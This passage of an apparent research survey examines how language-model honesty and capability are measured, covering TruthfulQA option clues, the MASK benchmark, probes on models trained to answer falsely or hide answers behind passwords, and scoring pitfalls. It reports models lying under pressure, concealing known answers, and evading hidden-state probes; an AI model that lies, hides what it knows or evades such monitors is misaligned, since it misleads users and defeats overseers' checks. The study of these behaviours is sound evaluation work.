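The post also introduced a version with one right and one wrong answer per question, to address a flaw in MC1. Many testers had begun to show models all the options at once, and the wrong ones were often paraphrases of each other. TurnTrout (2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules for eliminating such options could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without the question. Most models did better on the new version than on MC1, which suggests that they hadn't relied much on such rules.

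The new version also has clues in its answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six features of the answers, including their length and the number of negations. It picked out right answers 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. Removing the negation features lowered its AUC from 0.715 to 0.592. Negations are common in right answers because the questions are about misconceptions, so the correct reply is often that something doesn't happen. Such clues may partly explain why Armstrong and colleagues' probe did almost as well on this test without the questions as with them.

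Namjoo and colleagues reduced the classifier's AUC to 0.528 by keeping only 476 of the 790 pairs, though a classifier that uses other clues might still do well on those pairs. *HalluLens* (2025) adds that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date. Even a perfect version of the test would measure whether answers are true without separately measuring what the model believes, so it couldn't distinguish a lie from a mistake.

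### MASK: comparing a statement with a belief

Ren and colleagues built MASK to supply that separate reading. It has 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking for a press statement that the truth would spoil.
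2. In separate conversations, the tester asks about the proposition three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, two related questions check that the answers fit together.
3. Another language model extracts the position taken in each reply.
4. A program compares the two. A lie is a statement under pressure that contradicts a consistent belief.

Evasive replies and cases without a consistent belief don't count as lies. The table gives some of the results, with the third column calculated from the first two:

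| Model | Lied | Honest | Evaded or had no belief | Correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so a model can score well by having few beliefs to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4%, although Claude gave more than three times as many honest answers. When Ren and colleagues excluded cases where the model had no belief, the correlation between honesty score and computing power was weaker but still negative. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied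 at least once.

A test that infers a model's belief from its text works on any chat model, including those whose weights are private. But because the test compares only written replies, a model that concealed a fact from everyone, with or without pressure, would appear to believe the falsehood and count as honest. Consistent answers are also limited evidence of belief, since a chat model's repeated samples often follow nearly the same path. The answer to a neutral prompt is still a sensible estimate of belief for ordinary facts that a model has no reason to hide.

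The method also assumes that the model's statements are its own testimony. Ren and colleagues tried to write prompts in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, but they didn't check the model's intention in each case. Some prompts give the model a draft containing falsehoods and ask it to continue, and others ask directly for disinformation. Writing such text may be harmful, but the text isn't clearly the model's own testimony.

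The MASK Benchmark checked its labels by asking GPT-4o after each reply, outside its assigned role, whether what it had said was true. Its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled as honest or lying. About 67% of those cases were labelled as lies, so always answering "I lied" would have matched that often. The answers therefore support the labels, but less strongly than the 83.6% match rate might appear to.

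The labels are less reliable for individual replies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compared them with the verdicts of a judge model that read each full conversation, and found low agreement. The judge model often found lies in conversations that MASK had labelled honest, because the tested model had lied about something other than the chosen proposition. The comparison between models may still hold if such errors affect all models to a similar extent.

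Newer models have reached much higher scores. On Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that uses 500 private examples, the highest score is 96.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scores 95.3%, and a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scores 53.0%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for Code World Model.

Models still get credit for evasion under these scores, which the forum post *Smarter models lie less* criticizes. Scale Labs puts evasive replies and missing beliefs at roughly 25–35% across models. If that range applies to the top model, it answered honestly only about 61–71% of the time.

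The same problem affects attempts to make models more honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% by adding a direction to its hidden states. In Ren and colleagues' results, the same model was honest 24.7% of the time and avoided lying 55.1% of the time. The starting score is close to 55.1%, so it probably counts evasions as well as honest answers, and some of the improvement may come from the model evading more often.

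### Models trained to answer as Bob

Hidden states offer evidence of a model's beliefs that doesn't depend on what it writes. To test this, researchers need models that give false answers to questions they can answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight base models on each of twelve tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a wrong rule when "Bob" appeared. For addition, Bob's rule raised the first digit of the sum by one, so 22 + 15 = 47 counted as correct.

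The probes were trained only on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output are the same, so they could have learned to follow either one. On Bob's prompts, where the two differ, probes on middle layers usually followed the truth. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the output instead, so a tester who checked only those layers could have missed the correct answer.

To summarise the results, they measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts a probe recovered:

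$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUC of the probe} - \text{AUC for Bob}}{\text{AUC for Alice} - \text{AUC for Bob}}$$

The AUCs for Bob and Alice come from last-layer probes trained on each character's own answers and scored against the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. It recovered 75% when the probe was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The AUC in that test was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

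This early result shows that a model can represent the right answer in its middle layers while it writes a wrong one. It is weaker evidence about lying, because the fine-tuning that taught the models Bob's rule also trained them on the correct answers. The models were also giving the answers that training had linked to a name, which is closer to playing a part than to deceiving someone.

### Which option the model recognises

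*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test from police work. In that test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto shows a model a multiple-choice question and reads the hidden state at the last token of each option.

The probe is a single contrast direction. For each question in a set that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything, Dingeto takes the hidden state $x_{\text{right}}$ of the right option and subtracts the average over the wrong ones, $\bar{x}_{\text{wrong}}$. Averaging these differences over the questions gives the direction $w$, and each option $j$ in a new question gets the score $r_j$:

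$$w = \text{average of } (x_{\text{right}} - \bar{x}_{\text{wrong}}), \qquad r_j = x_j \cdot w$$

The model is said to recognise the option with the highest score. If hidden states had only two numbers and $w$ were (2, 0), for example, an option with hidden state (4, 1) would score 8 and one with (1, 5) would score 2, so the probe would choose the first.

Dingeto calls the method reference-free because it doesn't need a separate honest model or a collection of labelled statements. It normally needs some questions with known answers, but as few as ten gave an accuracy of 0.82 on Gemma-2-9B. A version that finds the direction without labels did almost as well.

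When a prompt told eight models to contradict what they knew, the probe found the concealed answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions that the models couldn't answer even when honest, its accuracy was only 0.28 to 0.40, where guessing gives 0.25. This comparison is the most convincing part of the study, because a probe that chose options by their wording should have done well on both groups. The answer was readable mainly in the middle layers, as in the Bob experiments.

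The probe also worked on models trained to hide answers. It scored 0.85 on a version of Gemma-2-9B that answered correctly only after a trigger, and 0.93 on another that needed a password.

By contrast, unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge, lowered the probe's accuracy on Gemma-2-9B from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never been able to answer. The drop was smaller in some other cases, such as from 0.91 to 0.51 with one method on Zephyr-7B. Low probe accuracy doesn't prove that the weights have lost the information, since other researchers have recovered some unlearned knowledge with a little further training.

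A steering test checked whether the direction affects the model's answers. On questions that Gemma-2-9B could answer, Dingeto added a multiple of $w$ to the hidden states at the tokens of a wrong option:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j + \alpha w$$

The model then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of matched size. Adding the output direction for the option's letter at the same tokens had no effect, so $w$ wasn't simply making the letter more probable. The direction can therefore influence the answer, but it usually didn't, and Dingeto didn't establish that the model needs it.

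The output sometimes reveals concealment almost as well as hidden states do. On the password-locked model, a separate detector that had to distinguish answers the model concealed from answers it didn't know had an AUC of 0.89 with hidden states, 0.85 with output features, and 0.93 with both. Hidden states helped most when a model gave its false answer confidently. However, a model trained against a hidden-state probe can evade it.

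### Telling ignorance, misreporting and format errors apart

A single reading can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that misreports it or gives it in the wrong format. The table shows which pattern of readings, all taken on the same questions, would support each explanation.

| Reading | Does not know | Knows and misreports | Answers in the wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
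| Whole reply to a neutral question | Wrong, or changes between samples | Right, and stays right when reworded | Right when a person reads all of it |
| Ranking of the offered answers | Near chance | Often good, but may be poor in the prompt that invites a lie | Good after correcting the cut-off, letter or scored position |
| Probe checked against text clues | Near chance | Good, even where the reply is false | Good |
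| Reply under test | A guess, or a refusal | A clear statement of the opposite | Something the scorer misreads, or the same answer to everything |
| What restores the right answer | Supplying the missing fact | Removing the reason to mislead | Changing the prompt's format or the scoring rule |

If the neutral reply, the ranking and the probe all favour "arthritis", the model probably has a firm misconception, and its false reply to the user is honest.

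The evidence that a model is misreporting is much stronger when its neutral reply agrees with the probe, because the two can fail for different reasons. Without that reply, a confident probe alongside a confidently wrong output, the pattern Liu and colleagues label "deception", isn't enough to show misreporting.

Even the full pattern for misreporting doesn't show whether the false answer is the model's own or one it is giving in someone else's voice. A tester can check by keeping the question and the pressure the same and changing who is supposed to be speaking. If the false answer appears only when the model writes for a character or continues someone else's draft, this suggests imitation. If it also appears when the model answers as the Assistant and the user needs the truth, the evidence of dishonesty is much stronger.

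## What each readout can show about capability

A model that answers a question wrongly may still be able to answer it correctly. When a report claims that a model "can" do something, it could mean any of three things:

- Use: the model gives the right answer when people use it as intended, with ordinary questions and settings.
- Reach: the model would give the right answer with a better prompt, more samples or more time to reason.
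- Information: the model's weights or hidden states contain the answer, whether or not any reply gives it.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. Qwen3-0.6B got half of the logic questions right with a plain prompt and 82% with four worked examples, so it could produce many right answers that it didn't give with the plain prompt. A model can also hold information about answers it doesn't produce, as with the right answers that a probe ranked first but the model never wrote in 1,000 samples.

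| Claim | Readouts that can support it | Errors that lower the score | Errors that raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Whole replies to ordinary prompts | A short length limit, or a scorer that misses right answers | Showing answer options that users wouldn't have, or a lenient grader |
| Reach | Whole replies across several prompts and many samples | Trying too few prompts, or poor examples | Picking the best reply with the answer key |
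| Information | Rankings of offered answers, margins, probes | Reading the wrong token or layer, or using a bad cut-off | Clues in the answers, or knowledge that the probe or decoder adds |

To show that a model can do a task, an evaluator has to rule out errors that raise its score. Showing that it can't, as in a test for dangerous abilities, means ruling out errors that lower the score, which is harder because there is always another prompt to try. Even the order of the examples in a prompt can matter. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five solved examples in five different orders, and its accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

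Repeated sampling can also overstate what a model can do. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. Pass@k is therefore weak evidence of capability on multiple-choice tests unless the tester can pick the right sample without the answer key.

### When likelihood and written answers disagree about the better model

*DAVINCI-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested base models on MMLU in two ways. When the offered answers were scored by likelihood, OLMo-2-7B was slightly ahead of Qwen-2.5-3B, with 65.93% to 65.73%. When the models wrote out their reasoning and an answer, Qwen led by 2.90 points.

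MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so OLMo's lead under likelihood scoring was about 28 questions, which chance could easily explain. The first result is better described as a tie and the second as a clear lead for Qwen.

Qin and colleagues think the difference comes from question-and-answer pairs in the pretraining data, which train a model to turn the information it has learned into an explicit answer. This is plausible, but they compared finished models that differ in many other ways, and Qwen's developers have not published its training data. Only the written version let the models reason, so better reasoning could produce the same pattern.

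Another of their results shows that a written test can understate what a model knows. OLMo-2-7B's written answers scored 1.67% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions where guessing would score about 10%. The score is so far below that level that many of the replies probably contained no answer the scorer could read.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows a much larger reversal. It tests whether models can answer as a writer from a given time and place between 1831 and 1930 would have. One model, Talkie-1930, learned only from text written before 1931. On questions about knowledge and inference, Talkie scored 44.0% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 38.0% when the researchers scored the offered answers by likelihood. When the models wrote their own answers, Talkie passed 20.3% of these questions and the instruction-tuned Qwen passed 50.2%.

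A model scores well on likelihood if it assigns high probability to period prose, but to write a good answer it must understand the question and produce something suitable. Underwood and colleagues suggest using likelihood to study how a period's writers expressed themselves, and written answers to judge a chatbot for students. Qin and colleagues similarly recommend written answers for evaluating chatbots, and likelihood for evaluating systems that use a model to score or rank text.

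### What the list of options adds

Users rarely give a chatbot five possible answers to choose from. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much such a list helps. They asked six chatbots with web search on about same-day BBC News stories in six languages. For one day's 150 questions, they used two versions, one with five options and one that required a written answer. This gave 850 pairs of results rather than 900 because Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 of the questions.

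Average accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without them, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. The gap was 22 points for GPT-4o-mini, 13 for Grok 4 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro. The chatbots' ranking stayed the same.

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this gap. A chatbot that could answer 83.6% of the questions and picked at random from five options for the rest would score 86.9%, a gain of about 3 points. The options probably also helped the chatbots rule out wrong answers, search for the right details and give an answer as specific as the question required.

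The main study used 2,100 multiple-choice questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended. Turning off web search lowered accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%, still above the 20% expected from guessing. Some questions were about older background facts, such as the date a Turkish district was created, but the models must have reached many of the other answers by inference or elimination. A score of 55% on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a model contains the information.

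TruthfulQA isn't the only multiple-choice test whose options give away answers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 83% on the new two-option version of TruthfulQA. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. The options therefore contain clues, though these results don't show that models normally rely on them. Without this training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

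Chandak and colleagues also noticed that models usually solve a multiple-choice question as if there were no options, then try again if their answer isn't on the list. A model can therefore use the list to detect certain mistakes, a check that a user's question wouldn't provide.

Recognising a good answer can also be easier than writing one. Underwood and colleagues took model-written answers that had scored below half marks and asked each model to choose between its own answer and a real one from the period. Every reasoning model they tested chose the real answer 71% to 84% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

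This is evidence that the models had information they hadn't used when writing. Some of that information may have been only about style, since nearly all the models wrote in a recognisably machine-like way and the alternative was always the authentic text. The result doesn't show that the models could have fixed their answers, because a user wouldn't have that text to offer as an alternative.

### Matching written answers to a reference

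Testers long preferred multiple choice partly because free text was hard to grade. Chandak and colleagues argue that recent models have removed this obstacle. In their method, answer matching, a model answers the question without seeing any options. A second model, which doesn't have to solve the problem itself, then checks whether the reply means the same as a reference answer.

They compared grading methods on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to hard mathematics problems, where a program can check a written answer reliably. They measured agreement with the program by Scott's π, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

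$$\pi = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If two graders each mark a random 90% of answers as right, they will agree 82% of the time, but π will be 0, whereas perfect agreement would give 1.

| Method | π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the reply to the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches the reply to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the reply without a reference | 0.72 |
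| The tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

A very small model given the reference answer graded answers better than a very large model without it. Of the errors from multiple choice, 85% gave the model credit for problems it couldn't solve in writing. Judging each option separately put the model's overall accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it was often wrong about which problems the model had solved.

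Cloze scoring did worst, probably because it gives the model no room to work out a solution. It was judged against whether the model could write the right answer, so its π of 0.07 shows that it is a poor guide to that ability on these problems. The result doesn't show whether cloze scoring is a poor guide to stored facts.

Chandak and colleagues had people grade four leading models' ordinary-language answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. When recent models graded by checking whether each answer matched a reference, they agreed with the human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with each other. When the strongest models graded without a reference, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

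Removing the options lowered scores on GPQA Diamond by more than 20 points, and the best model tested scored 60%. It also changed the ranking of the 17 models. For example, R1-Distill-Llama-70B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, while several GPT models rose. The news study found no change in ranking, perhaps because it compared only six chatbots and some had very different scores.

Answer matching works only when a question has one right answer that the model can identify without the options. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions for this reason, and science and mathematics made up a larger share of those that remained. They didn't test whether the grader would wrongly accept a vague reply or a list of several answers.

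### Where a reply stops and which part counts

Even on problems with a single numerical answer, the score can depend on the test's settings. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set and varied only the length cap, the number of tokens after which the software stops the reply.

| Length cap (tokens) | Accuracy | Replies that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
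| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The share of replies that hit the cap shows why it would be wrong to conclude from the first score that the model can't do school mathematics, even though that score alone would look like strong evidence for it. Raising the cap makes little difference once nearly all replies finish. In a second run, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only 7 of the 1,319 answers.

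Reasoning models need a larger token cap. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode and kept the cap at 256 tokens, the model used them all on reasoning and never reached its reply. Its accuracy was 8.4%, compared with 51.55% at the same cap with reasoning off. Those two scores alone would suggest that reasoning made the model much worse.

The scorer then has to find the answer in the text. Verma saved one set of replies and applied three extraction rules to it:

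- Taking the last number in the reply gave 90.37%.
- Taking the number after the marker "####" gave 87.87%.
- Looking for phrases such as "answer is", or for a number after an equals sign, gave 54.59%.

The first rule did best here, but it could fail on replies that end with a different number, such as one from a check of the result. The second missed some right answers that weren't next to the marker. The third often picked a number from the middle of the working.

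The news study had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Of the chatbots' 1,497 errors, 137 were replies that contained the correct information but broke the required format. These replies lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

### What outside testers cannot see

Many of the readouts described above need access that leading providers don't give. OpenAI's interface returned token probabilities for GPT-4o, but some newer models are more restricted. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't return log-probabilities or let users set the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. When these newer models do return probabilities, the probabilities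 describe the model with its reasoning switched off, which isn't how most people would use it on a hard problem.

Developers can call Claude through software written for OpenAI's models, but the log-probability field in the responses is always empty, according to *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide to this interface. Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface doesn't yet support log-probabilities, according to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum. That reply may be out of date, and Google's own interface may differ.

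Without token probabilities, a tester can't score offered answers by likelihood or check the options' total probability. Repeated sampling is a poor substitute when a model strongly favours one answer. In the invented example with margins of 6 for a true conclusion and 4 for a false one, a model sampled at a temperature of 1 would answer NO about once in 400 replies to the true one and once in 56 to the false one. A tester would need hundreds of replies to each question to see the difference. Adding worked examples to the prompt is a way to look for the same problem with fewer replies, and it requires only the model's text output.

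A tester without access to hidden states can't use probes, lenses or activation oracles, and so can't tell whether a model lacks an answer or has it but never expresses it. Claims about what information a closed model contains then depend on whether some prompt brings it out, and failing to find such a prompt is weak evidence that the information is absent. Low probe accuracy isn't conclusive either, as the experiments on unlearning showed.

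Nearly all published evidence from hidden states comes from open models well below the frontier. The main exceptions are DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and a few studies of Claude models. Several probe studies used versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In Underwood and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B passed 25.5% of the questions on knowledge and inference, and GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1%. The probe's advantage on the logic questions shrank in larger models, but nobody outside the companies that build frontier models can check whether it continues to shrink in those models.

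### What to report

A report can easily leave out a detail that affects accuracy. Verma's two experiments both tested Qwen3-8B on the same problems with the same software, greedy decoding and a cap of 512 tokens. The first gave an accuracy of 92.04%, while the best of the three extraction rules in the second gave 90.37%. The published settings don't explain the difference, which may come from the prompt or the exact extraction rule. Software can also affect accuracy, and Verma cites a 2026 study in which one model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five programs for running it.

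A report on a model's capability should therefore state:

- whether the claim is about use, reach or information
- the exact model version, whether it is a base or chat model, whether its reasoning was on, and the software that ran it
- the full prompt, including any examples and their order, and whether the model saw the answer options
- the readout itself: the token position and formula for a probability, the layer and training labels for a probe, or the extraction rule and grader for text
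- the length cap, the decoding method, the number of samples, and the share of replies that hit the cap
- how often the readout failed, such as the share of replies without a readable answer or the options' total probability
- the score from guessing, the score from the options or text clues alone, and the result of a second readout on the same questions

For instance, "Qwen3-8B scores 93% on GSM8K" could become "With reasoning off, greedy decoding and a cap of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-8B wrote the right answer to 93.18% of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and 0.2% of its replies hit the cap." Another tester could try to reproduce the result if the report also gave the prompt and extraction rule.
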